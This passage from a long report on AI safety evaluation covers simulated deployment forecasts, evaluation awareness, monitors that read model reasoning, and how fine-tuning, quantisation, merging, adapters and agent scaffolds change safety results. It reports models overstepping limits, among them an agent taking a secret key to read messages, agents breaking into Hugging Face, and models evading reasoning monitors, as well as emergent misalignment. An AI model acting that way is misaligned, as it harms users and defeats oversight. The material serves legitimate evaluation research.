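To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue real conversations between people and GPT-5.4, which gave them r(5.4 → 5.4). If the simulation perfectly matched the real service, this rate would equal r(5.4). The largest errors persisted, so they came mostly from flaws in the simulation rather than from the use of older conversations. The researchers estimate that a perfect simulation would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5, and say they have since corrected the main suspected flaw.

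The method looks strongest on evaluation awareness. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.38% for real ones. This makes sense, because nearly everything the model reads in a simulation comes from a real user.

### Simulating agents, and the forecast for Astra

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they act on files, websites and other programs. Letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm that the simulation is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another language model imitate the responses of the tools the agent uses. That model can look up how the tools responded in the original session and run code in a copy of the files as they were at the time.

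To check how realistic this method is, the researchers showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would pick the simulated one as real half the time. This judge did so in 11.6% of comparisons with a basic simulator and 49.5% with the full version.

OpenAI ran 54,218 of its employees' past programming tasks through both the new model, Astra, and GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. In one flagged run, an employee had asked for help with duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages without asking for permission.

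The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. McNemar's test gives a statistic of at least (73 − 34)² / (73 + 34), or about 14.2, well above the usual threshold of 3.84. A fault in the monitor is more plausible, because it relied on the models' written reasoning, and Astra's reveals less than Sol's did. If the monitor was only 47% as likely to catch serious misbehaviour by Astra as by Sol, the two models actually misbehaved equally often.

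The simulation was also less convincing than the one in the earlier experiment. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, picked Astra's simulated run as the real one in 42.6% of comparisons. Astra showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of its runs and Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. OpenAI considers the judge's result more informative than these rates, because several different models had produced the original sessions. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This check is useful, but it can't rule out awareness that a model doesn't write down.

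### Where the forecasts stop

OpenAI recommends using deployment simulation alongside other tests. In its experiments, the method could not measure misbehaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. If a model did something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including a case, while a service with 100 million conversations a week would produce about ten cases every week. Testers can look for such failures with deliberately difficult prompts, but those tests lack the realism that made the simulation convincing.

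The records also come from people using the old product. If a new model can control a computer for a whole day, short chats with the old one contain few requests that would use this ability. The ChatGPT study left out business customers, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so it provides little evidence about a release that first reaches those groups. It also simulated only one reply at a time, so it missed how a person who gets an unexpected answer may go on to ask something that nobody would have asked the old model.

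Rates of misbehaviour change even without a new model. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. The most recent conversations therefore probably give the best forecast, but that forecast can go out of date.

Outsiders also face an obstacle because the records are private. The researchers tried using WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, instead. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. Using the WildChat forecasts, the researchers could pick the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An independent tester could learn something from such forecasts, but not enough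 to overrule a developer.

None of this would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. The model was working on hacking tasks in a test environment, and no sample of ordinary conversations would include anything like that.

### What the critics would add

In a *staged release*, a developer gives a model to a few users first. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reserve their strongest hacking configurations for vetted customers. This limits the damage from abilities that the tests underestimated. But vetted security professionals don't behave like the general public, so a first stage without incidents is weak evidence that a wide release would be safe.

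*Monitoring with rollback* means watching the model in use and returning to the previous version if something goes wrong. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use, both inside the company and among customers. Inside the company, the system can page staff who can stop a task, which matters because in June the alarm worked but the evaluation continued. Rollback suits faults such as excessive flattery, where restoring the old version ends the problem, but it can't recover stolen data or copied weights.

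*Embedded evaluators* are outsiders who work inside an AI company while it is developing a model. In a podcast recorded in May 2026, Rob Wiblin described an early trial in which a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic, imagining being a malicious version of Claude and working out how to launch an unauthorised copy within the company. In September, Anthropic committed to using embedded evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to do the same.

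The value of these pledges depends on how freely the evaluators can work. When OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse the Hugging Face incident, it limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That excluded the missed warnings of May and June. Chan complains more generally that companies grant access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. An evaluator who works in a company's offices sees more, but is just as dependent on the company unless a law or contract guarantees access and the right to publish.

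A *safety case* can also be made before release. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) want regulators to make developers state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations. These include the assumptions that the developer has thought of every important route to harm, that the test tasks are a fair substitute for the real danger, and that the testers have brought out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart argue that developers can't yet justify many of these assumptions well.

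Before continuing a training run, a developer could make the same kind of argument about containment. For OpenAI's research model, the argument would have had to state that the agents could not reach the internet or communicate with one another. The internal team's observations in late May would have contradicted both claims and given the company a clear reason to stop. But someone would still have had to notice the contradiction, and the leaders who dealt with the first security problem on 5 July did not know how the agents were using the message store.

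### Predictions that outsiders can check

Much of this dispute can be tested. On the day of a release, a developer could publish the rate it expects for each kind of misbehaviour, with a margin of error. Some months later, it could publish the rates the same graders found in real use. Williams and colleagues themselves suggest putting both the forecasts and the later checks in system cards. An independent body would need to confirm that the developer had not changed the graders in between, and check a sample of conversations for misbehaviour the graders had missed.

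Releases that add a major tool or reach a new group of users would provide the best evidence, because the critics expect forecasts to fail there. If the forecasts stayed within a factor of two through several such releases, the claim that tests can't predict ordinary use would be much weaker. If errors like the one over calculator hacking kept recurring, the critics would be right to reject a good forecast as a basis for release.

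Break-ins are too rare to score this way, so developers would instead have to publish how often agents got past their restrictions during training and testing, how long it took someone to notice, and whether that person stopped the run.

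## Do small changes to a model have small effects?

A developer that has spent weeks testing a model would like the results to apply to the next version too. If small changes to a model have small effects, most old results still hold after a light update, a laboratory can renew a certificate with little new testing, and a developer can decide when to retest by measuring the size of the change. Anthropic's former rule set the threshold for retesting at four times the effective compute, and European guidelines use a third of the original training compute to decide when someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties. But if a small change can have a large effect, such thresholds will miss some of the updates that most need testing.

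Developers can measure the size of a change to the weights without running any tests. They can count the compute it used or the number of training examples. They can also calculate the *weight distance*, which treats the old and new weights as two points and measures the straight line between them:

d = √((w₁′ − w₁)² + (w₂′ − w₂)² + … + (wₙ′ − wₙ)²)

Here w₁ is the first of the model's n weights before the change, and w₁′ is the same weight afterwards. These measures take little compute, but they are useful as triggers only if they predict how the model will behave.

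### Harmless data and weaker refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence that small changes to a model might not have small effects. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small version of Llama 2 on public collections of everyday requests with helpful answers, then sent the models 330 requests that a safe model should refuse. After training on Alpaca, one of these collections, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fully harmful answers to 31.8% of the 330 requests, up from 5.5%, and Llama 2 did so for 16.1%, up from 0.3%.

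A likely reason is that the new examples rewarded the models for doing what the user asked and almost never for declining. A customer who fine-tunes a model on such data might not notice the damage, because their own tests cover the new task, which the model now does better. Adding examples of refusals to the training data helped but did not fully restore the old behaviour. Fine-tuning on deliberately harmful data weakens refusals much more.

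Both models are old, so the figures are a poor guide to how much a current model would lose. The finding still matters for deciding when to retest, because a developer that skipped the refusal tests whenever the new data looked harmless would have missed both regressions.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In 2025, and later in *Nature*, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a stranger side effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw and doesn't mention it. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including dangerous advice and arguments that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. Several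 open models showed the same effect, mostly more weakly. The researchers call it *emergent misalignment*.

They also trained two control copies of GPT-4o. One, trained on 6,000 examples of secure code, gave no misaligned answers. The other, trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class, gave almost none. All three copies were trained on the same number of examples with similar amounts of compute, so a retest trigger based on either measure could not have distinguished the misaligned copy from the controls.

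The effect was much weaker with 500 different examples of undisclosed flaws than with 6,000. But training on even 6,000 examples takes very little compute. Suppose each example has 500 tokens and the original training used 10 trillion tokens. Compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so one pass over the new data would use about 0.00003% of the original compute. A threshold of one third of the original compute would be about a million times too high to catch this change.

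Later work reproduced the effect with other data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Its score on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

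They then tried a remedy called *activation steering*. Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way from its input to its output. The researchers worked out from the original model which direction in those numbers corresponds to honesty, and pushed the damaged model's activations that way while it wrote its answers. The results for two versions of the method were uneven:

| Measure | Original model | After fine-tuning | With steering |
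|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 0% | 40.7% | 24.2% or 20.8% |
| Average alignment score | 98.7 | 45.2 | 60.9 or 60.6 |
| Honesty on MASK | 56.3% | 46.2% | 79.4% or 74.6% |

A tester who measured only honesty would have concluded that the remedy had made the model better than the original, even though more than a fifth of its answers were still misaligned. A model therefore needs a broad test after a repair, as it does after other changes.

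In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule, which sets how strongly training adjusts the weights at each stage, looking for a run that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned. They found no strong example. They also compared activations before and after fine-tuning, and found that training had shifted them in similar directions for the training prompts and the unrelated evaluation questions. This may be why training on one subject affects answers about others.

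Their most useful result for testers is that a model's activations on an evaluation question before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answers to that question would be afterwards. If this also worked for ordinary updates, a developer could use the old model's activations to choose which tests to run on the new one. So far the evidence comes from models that researchers deliberately trained on bad data.

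Few customers would train a model on thousands of concealed security flaws, and most answers from Betley's main model were still acceptable. We therefore can't infer much from emergent misalignment about how often ordinary fine-tuning goes badly wrong. But it is strong evidence that a small dataset or a narrow subject doesn't rule out such a failure.

### Quantisation

Quantisation stores a model's existing weights less precisely and, unlike fine-tuning, teaches it nothing new. It can still change many of the model's answers while barely changing its average score. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta et al., 2024) compared six quantisation schemes with the original 16-bit models on seven tasks. Accuracy changed by at most 2%, but for all except one scheme, many individual answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right, up to 13.6% of them.

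If accuracy falls by two points and 13.6% of the answers flip, 78 answers in every 1,000 have changed from right to wrong and 58 from wrong to right. Many of these flips probably involve questions on which the original model gave two options nearly equal probabilities. If it gave one option 51% and another 49%, a slight rounding error could reverse their order, while an answer with a probability of 95% would stay the same. Flips on such questions go both ways, so they mostly cancel out in the average. That makes them less worrying than the loss of refusals after fine-tuning, but they aren't harmless. The compressed models also did worse on MT-Bench, a test that uses multi-turn conversations.

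The exception, with negligible flips, stored the weights with 8 bits and left the activations at 16. Eight bits allow 256 values for each weight, while four bits allow 16. If the values are evenly spaced over the same range, the gaps between them are 17 times as wide with four bits, and so are the largest rounding errors. In this one respect, the size of the change is a reasonable guide to the size of its effect. This is consistent with the Alteron experiment, which found only one regression after 8-bit quantisation of a small text classifier.

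Newer work looks at probabilities as well as final answers, because a model can become much less certain without changing its first choice. A common measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities is the *KL divergence*. For each possible token, it takes the old probability p and the new probability q, and adds up:

KL = Σ p × ln(p / q)

*Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) objects that probabilities close to zero can distort this sum. A token that falls from 1% to one in a billion adds about 0.16 to the sum, while one that falls from 50% to 40% adds about 0.11, although users are far more likely to notice the second change. Probabilities this close to zero are common when a model has very few bits per weight.

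The paper also cites a recent finding that quantisation can destroy a model's safety alignment while barely changing its accuracy or perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text). This is a reason to repeat the refusal tests after compression, though one finding doesn't establish how often this happens.

### Distance and direction

Some basic calculus helps explain why one change to billions of weights can do almost nothing while another transforms a model. Let f be a measure of some behaviour, such as how strongly the model leans towards refusing a particular request. For a very small change to the weights, the effect on f is approximately

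Δf ≈ g₁Δw₁ + g₂Δw₂ + … + gₙΔwₙ

where Δw₁ is the change to the first weight and g₁ is how sensitive f is to that weight. The terms can be positive or negative. If they cancel, f stays where it was even though the weights have moved a long way. If they all have the same sign, a short move can have a large effect.

Rounding errors are close to random, so their effects largely cancel. In a model with a billion weights, a random change typically has about 1/31,600 (one over the square root of a billion) of the effect of the most damaging change of the same length. But training moves the weights in whatever direction most improves the answers to the training examples. If that direction also affects refusals, the small effects of changing each weight add up.

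The approximation fails for larger changes, and real rounding errors are not perfectly random. But it explains why weight distance alone is a bad trigger for retesting. A threshold low enough to flag every harmful round of fine-tuning would also flag many harmless ones, and a change to the instructions or filters leaves the weight distance at zero.

### How OpenAI tests models derived from others

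OpenAI has several models that it either made from an existing model or documents alongside one. The company's *Deployment safety* page covers GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-Rosalind-6 in addenda to earlier system cards, while GPT-6 Cyber has its own card. GPT-Rosalind-5.5, an older biology model, is a useful comparison.

| Model | How OpenAI made or describes it | What it measured | What stayed the same |
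|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5, June 2026 | Further training of GPT-5.5 for biology | Biology | Safety training and, according to OpenAI, abilities outside biology |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, October 2026 | A cheaper model for operating desktop software | Refusals, malicious instructions, behaviour as an agent | The protections built for GPT-6 Astra |
| GPT-Rosalind-6, October 2026 | Astra's weights with wider limits on biology answers | Eight biology tests, among others | The weights and the risk ratings |
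| GPT-6 Cyber, November 2026 | Astra with further training for security work | Writing exploits and staying in scope, among others | The Critical rating in cybersecurity |

GPT-Rosalind-6 is the clearest case because it has the same weights as Astra. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), OpenAI added no training and changed only what the model will answer and who may use it. On a test of unwritten laboratory know-how, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and got 63.3% right, while Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and got 78.3% right.

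The comparison also helps check OpenAI's method of counting refusals as correct. Astra scored 90% by this method, and Rosalind-6, which attempted more of the questions, scored 85%. The estimate for Astra was therefore probably somewhat high, as OpenAI intended. Both scores are above the 80% threshold, and by this method both models passed three of the four High thresholds.

The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) has sections on all four of the High tests and on four prediction tests, including the one on bat coronaviruses, although OpenAI could have argued that identical weights made new biology tests unnecessary. Testing again was sensible because the company had changed the behaviour that hides a model's ability from testers. Small differences in test setup can also affect the result. On the day it released Rosalind-6, OpenAI corrected one of Astra's biology scores from 61.6%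 to 59.2%, because SecureBio had given web search to Astra but not to the models it was compared with.

Rosalind-5.5 had gone through extra training, yet OpenAI published less about it. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives no results outside biology, on the grounds that the model's other capabilities are comparable to those of GPT-5.5 and that it received the same safety training. The company may have run more tests than it published, but its justification is the weakest of the four. Similar ability is no evidence of similar conduct, and in emergent misalignment, training in one field changed conduct in others. The same safety training also doesn't guarantee the same result if one model then learns something else.

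### Cyber and Terra

GPT-6 Cyber is the best recent evidence for the other side. Training a model to break into software seems at least as risky as training it to write flawed code, and it made the model more capable. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber beat Astra on most of OpenAI's security tasks, even excluding those Astra refused. On ExploitGym, it succeeded 48.5% of the time, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber.

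But it hardly ever went beyond its assignment. It attacked a decoy target outside the permitted area in 0.07% of runs in a version of ExploitGym without special safety instructions, and never did so with them. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* gives a rate of 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. Narrow training in a dangerous skill can therefore have little effect on whether a model stays within its limits, at least on this test. Betley's control with the security class is consistent with this, since what the model learned there also depended on whether the user had a legitimate purpose.

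These figures come from OpenAI, and independent checks are limited so far. Astra also passed the same kind of decoy test before it was caught attacking other people's projects in the AI Security Institute's exercise. Running that exercise on both Astra and GPT-6 Cyber would be a much better test of whether the extra training had side effects.

Refusal results carry over less well than this. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95% of a set of security requests, while the standard GPT-5.6 with its safeguards on completed 1.5%. OpenAI intended this difference, but a customer who used one model's refusal results to predict the other's would be wrong about most of these requests.

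The new tests of GPT-6.1 Terra found a problem that the overall figures hid. OpenAI rates Terra as Critical in cybersecurity and gives it the protections it built for Astra, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* (2026). OpenAI also found Terra more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and to be honest about obstacles. In a simulation of 48,690 tasks, a monitor raised 22 serious flags, or 0.045%, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 公示 GPT-6.1 Terra 安全测试*, which relays a report by BleepingComputer. That was 42% fewer than for GPT-6 Sol and 64% fewer than for GPT-5.6 Sol.

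Among the less serious flags, Terra had higher rates than Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol for hiding uncertainty, getting round restrictions, leaking data and destructive actions. In a coding exercise with several agents, it took unauthorised actions in 11 of 80 samples, or 13.75%, compared with 1.25% for GPT-6.1 Sol. If Sol's figure also comes from 80 samples, it represents a single case, and a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. OpenAI cautions that results from simulations may not match behaviour in real use. Even so, a developer that had relied on results from Sol, a model of the same generation, would have underestimated Terra's rate of unauthorised actions in this exercise by a factor of eleven.

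### When old results have held

Applying one model's test results to a similar model is often reasonable. GPT-5.5 Pro used the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with far more computing power for each answer, and OpenAI tested it separately only where it thought the extra power mattered. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi accepts this in most cases but criticizes how little the tests cover. For the GPT-5.1 models, OpenAI described its safety measures as largely the same as for GPT-5 but still published new baseline measurements. By then it had also added tests for mental health and emotional dependence.

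A small step in the version number is not a reason to rely on older test results, as GPT-6.1 Astra showed. GPT-6.2 Astra matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but as thezvi notes, it was also the first model OpenAI had released to the public that reached the High level for AI self-improvement, and it was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. OpenAI did not rely on the older results, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers all three fields of severe risk again.

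### What predicts a change in behaviour

On this evidence, compute is the worst of the three measures. It cannot distinguish Betley's misaligned model from its well-behaved controls, and it is close to zero for most changes customers make. The amount of data has some predictive value, but only if the developer already knows the data are harmful. Weight distance can help compare two levels of quantisation, but it fails for fine-tuning and new instructions.

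A large change is still a good reason to test, but it is a mistake to skip testing because a change is small. Whether earlier results can be reused depends more on the kind of result than on the size of the change. If the weights are the same and the testers accounted for refusals, results about what a model *can* do should mostly carry over, as they did from Astra to Rosalind-6. Results about what it *tends* to do, such as refusing a request or staying in scope, are much less safe to reuse after any change to the weights or instructions. Further training can change both what a model can do and what it tends to do.

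A larger experiment could settle how far this holds. Researchers would take several open models and make hundreds of changes to each, including ordinary fine-tuning, compression and new system prompts. Within each kind of change, they would vary the compute, the data and how far the weights move, to separate the effect of a change's size from the effect of its kind. They would run the same broad set of tests before and after each change, and the people choosing the tests would not know which changes were planned. Repeating the tests on each unchanged model would show how much scores vary by chance.

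The researchers would then use half of the changes to find the best rule for predicting serious regressions, and test it on the other half. They should keep some kinds of change entirely out of the first half, because developers will keep inventing new kinds. They would compare a rule based on the size of the change, a rule based on the type of data, and predictions from the old model's activations like those in the work of Zhang and colleagues.

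The winning rule would be useful only if it were right about the changes it exempts from testing. To show that fewer than 1% of exempted changes cause a serious regression, the researchers would have to test about 300 of them in full and find no serious regressions, as with the 300 random prompts in the *Lumos* calculation. That is a lot of testing for an academic group. Large developers already save many versions of each model during training and test some of them, so they could do much of this work with existing records if they were willing to publish the failures.

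## Do tests of the parts hold for the combined system?

Many changes to a model combine parts that somebody has already tested separately. A firm might merge a model that refuses dangerous requests with one that is good at mathematics, or connect a tested model to a tested payment tool. If the test results for the parts also held for the combination, the firm could skip most of the new tests. The Milan group's virtual certificates, which derive a combined service's properties from those of its components, depend on a similar assumption.

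How the parts affect one another depends on how they are joined. Merging combines the weights of several models into a single set. Adapters leave the original weights unchanged, but two adapters attached to the same model both alter the same calculations. A scaffold connects complete models, tools and memory stores, which keep their own weights or code and interact by exchanging text and commands.

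### Merged weights

Merging usually starts with models that share an ancestor. Let θ₀ be the weights of the base model, and θ₁ and θ₂ the weights of two models fine-tuned from it. Subtracting the base gives the change that each round of fine-tuning made, τ₁ = θ₁ − θ₀ and τ₂ = θ₂ − θ₀. The merged model is

θ = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much of each change to keep. With both at 0.5, the result is the plain average of the two fine-tuned models. Two popular variants, TIES and DARE, first discard some of the changes. TIES also settles conflicts where one model raised a weight and the other lowered it.

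Averaging two models' weights doesn't average their behaviour. For example, suppose a network has only two weights, a and b, and multiplies its input by a and then by b. One model has a = b = 1 and another has a = b = −1. Both return their input unchanged, since 1 × 1 and (−1) × (−1) are both 1. The averaged model has a = b = 0 and returns zero for every input, so it lacks a property that both original models had.

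The weights of models fine-tuned from the same base rarely differ much. When the changes from fine-tuning are small, their effects roughly add up, so merging two models that both kept the base model's refusals should produce a model that mostly keeps them too. With larger changes, the effect of changing one weight depends on the values of the others, and tests of the parent models can't measure that.

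In an early study, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024), Hammoud and colleagues found that one badly aligned model in a simple merge could make the result unsafe. They judged safety by the replies to a fixed set of harmful prompts. In *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026), Ma, Shi and colleagues examined how far such a test can be trusted. They made 120 merged models from three open base models, using two donors, four merging methods and five values of λ. One donor was a harmless adapter trained on mathematics, and the other was an "uncensored" model that no longer refused harmful requests. The table gives the share of 400 harmful prompts that the models answered.

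| Base model | Before merging | With mathematics | With the uncensored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | as low as 9% | up to 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | as low as 7% | up to 54% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 51–65% | 51–65% |

The base model affected the results, while the method hardly did. The mathematics adapter did not harm the two models with strong refusals but made the model with weak refusals worse, so finding no harm with one base model does not guarantee the same for another. The apparent improvement in Qwen and Llama is mostly due to a scoring error involving requests for copyrighted text.

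The gap between Qwen and Llama was also wider under attack than on the fixed prompts. On a sample of 50 prompts, their mathematics merges at a middle setting answered 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama. Under an automated attack that kept adjusting each prompt, the rates were 28% and 12%. Under a second kind of attack, they were 66–76% for Qwen's merges and 22–24% for Llama's.

Merging did not cause this weakness, because the original Qwen went from 24% to 48% under the first attack. Gemma-2-9B, which the researchers added later, looked safest of all on fixed prompts, answering 2% after merging. Under the second attack, it answered 64% before the merge and 60% after. A tester who attacked the base models properly would have found the problem before the merge.

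Testing the donors is useful too. The researchers tried to screen donors by their weights alone, without running them, and missed one that raised the rate at which Qwen answered harmful prompts from 20% to 47%. That donor answered 63% of the harmful prompts on its own, so testing it with those prompts would have exposed it.

Merging can also destroy one safety skill while leaving another intact. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (*Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, 2026) fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B, a small model from Google. They trained one to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale and the other to refuse jailbreaks.

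| Model | Correct grades | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading model | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusing model | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average of the two | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| DARE and TIES together | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The refusal training had used about 262,000 examples, against 9,000 for grading, and had moved the weights in each layer four to five times as far as the grading training had. The larger change dominated the merged model. Cutting the refusal data to 9,000 examples didn't fix the grading under three of the four methods. Under the fourth, correct grades rose to 20.0%, but refusals fell to 29.2%. Guessing among four equally common grades would score 25%, so the merged models probably often gave no usable grade. This is one small model and one pair of skills, but it is a clear reason not to approve a merge on its refusal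 rate alone.

Other merges make a model safer. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that merging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning reduces the loss of safety, presumably because it restores part of what fine-tuning removed. Merging with an earlier version, from before instruction tuning, has the opposite effect. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes merging two instruction-tuned models, each with its base model. The merged models' safety scores on ToxiGen, a test for toxic text, fell to about the level of the base models, while their scores on hazardous knowledge barely changed.

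The paper argues that such a merge is at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. Averaging two models doesn't guarantee this, because the result can behave unlike either of them. A customer who expected it to behave like the tuned model also gets worse behavior.

Merging can also reduce ordinary quality. ReCatcher found that the logical correctness of code fell after a merge. *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, which covers sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion weights, found that text can degenerate even when overall performance seems to improve. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes adding clinical expertise without weakening safety as an open challenge.

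### Adapters on one base model

Permanently adding an adapter to a model's weights is itself a merge, so ordinary adapters can have the same side effects. In experiments by Ma, Shi and colleagues, Qwen answered 20% of harmful prompts without an adapter, 28% with one trained on everyday instructions, and 24% with one trained on code. Testing each adapter on the intended base model can reveal such effects.

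It can't find all of them. Ding (2026), in *Colluding LoRA*, reports that adapters which are harmless alone can be unsafe together. A firm that lets its staff combine adapters freely would therefore have to test combinations. With 100 adapters there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs and 100 × 99 × 98 / 6 = 161,700 triples. Suppose one safety test takes ten minutes on one machine:

| What the firm tests | Tests | Time on one machine |
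|---|---|---|
| Each adapter alone | 100 | 17 hours |
| Every pair | 4,950 | 34 days |
| Every triple | 161,700 | 3 years |

A large company could run these tests in parallel, but one more adapter would add 100 pairs and 4,950 triples, and a new version of the base model would require repeating them all. Public collections are much bigger. Ding considers one with 10,000 adapters, which has almost 50 million pairs.

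### Tools, memory and computing time

A scaffold can change a test result even when nothing is wrong with the model. For example, SecureBio's mistaken use of web search added only 2.4 points to GPT-6 Astra's biology score. The questions probably depended more on knowledge of laboratory work than on looking things up.

More computing time can help far more when the scaffold can tell whether an attempt has worked. If a model solves a hacking task 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model often repeats its mistakes, so the true gain is usually smaller. But an attacker can check each exploit by running it, and needs only one that works. Repeated attempts help much less with an essay, because nobody has a reliable way to pick the best one.

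The AI Security Institute counts repeated querying as scaffolding, along with internet access and file management. It uses these aids to look for the most a model can do, but acknowledges that it is far from knowing what a determined and skilled user could achieve. It also warns that testers will overestimate a model if they improve a scaffold on the same tasks they later use for the test, so it keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

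A capability test done without tools gives a rough minimum for what the model can do with them. If the model exceeds a danger threshold without tools, the developer can act on that result. If it stays below the threshold, the developer still has to test it with the best scaffold that users are likely to have, and again when a much better one appears.

Additions to an agent's tools and memory can also make it behave badly in combination, even when none does so alone. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, studied agents that improve their own scaffold by adding to their memory, rewriting their instructions and acquiring tools. In a simple example from the paper, a change to the instructions adds Bob to a group of people who may use the accounts on a list, and a change to the memory adds a bank account to that list. Either change alone is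 harmless, but together they give Bob access to the account.

To look for such failures, the researchers used the same open model, Qwen3-32B, throughout and ran each task four times, with the original scaffold, with each of two updates alone, and with both together. Nobody had designed the updates to do harm. The researchers counted a pair only if the first three runs were safe and neither update made the agent less useful. They then did the same with sets of three updates, requiring each update alone and every pair to pass first.

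| Collection of tasks | Pairs that failed together | Triples that failed together |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, banking tasks | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 15 of 138 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

This is the best evidence that tests of the parts can miss something in ordinary use. The researchers also read the record of each failure to confirm that it depended on both updates, so chance is a less likely explanation. The rates are less informative, because the collections contain very different tasks and one supplied only 11 usable pairs. Testing the parts was still useful, since the first three runs on AgentDojo excluded 443 of 600 candidate pairs.

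Trying every combination soon becomes impractical here too. If memory, instructions and tools each have n stored items, there are 3n² pairs of items from different components and n³ triples with one item from each. With ten items in each component, there are 1,300 combinations, and one new memory item adds 120.

### Systems of several models

Firms increasingly have several models work on one task, and some of those models may belong to other firms. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no certificate for single agents can sort safe pairs from unsafe ones in every case. Suppose a certifier wants a list of approved agents such that two agents are safe together exactly when both are on it. Suppose also that agent A₁ is safe with B₂ and A₂ is safe with B₁, but A₁ is unsafe with B₁ and A₂ is unsafe with B₂. The two safe pairs put all four agents on the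 list, so the list also approves the two unsafe pairs.

The certifier could avoid this by leaving A₁ and A₂ off the list, but that would also forbid safe combinations. The proof therefore allows a cautious certificate but rules out one that is both cautious enough and no stricter than necessary.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes a common way for such pairs to arise, in which a forbidden result requires two abilities and each agent has only one. Suppose one agent can read customer records but can't contact anyone outside the company, and another can send emails but can't see the records. Neither can leak the data alone, but they can do it together if the first can pass text to the second. Spera notes that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. He has a provisional patent on his method for checking for them.

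He found that 42.6% of 900 records of tasks with several tools included steps that needed more than one ability at once. This shows that such dependencies are normal in useful work, but not how often they lead to harm.

Interaction between models can also make a system less reliable. *Position* (2026), a paper on safety and fairness in groups of AI agents, describes systems whose results change with the order in which the models answer, and others in which an early judgement spreads whether or not it is right. Suppose three models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 89.6% of the time. If the second and third models adopt the first one's answer, the vote is right only 80% of the time, even though each model's test result was accurate.

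The same paper describes systems that meet a standard of fairness by failing to do their task. For example, a group of lending agents that rejected every applicant would pass a test of fairness alone, because it would treat all applicants equally, but no bank could use it.

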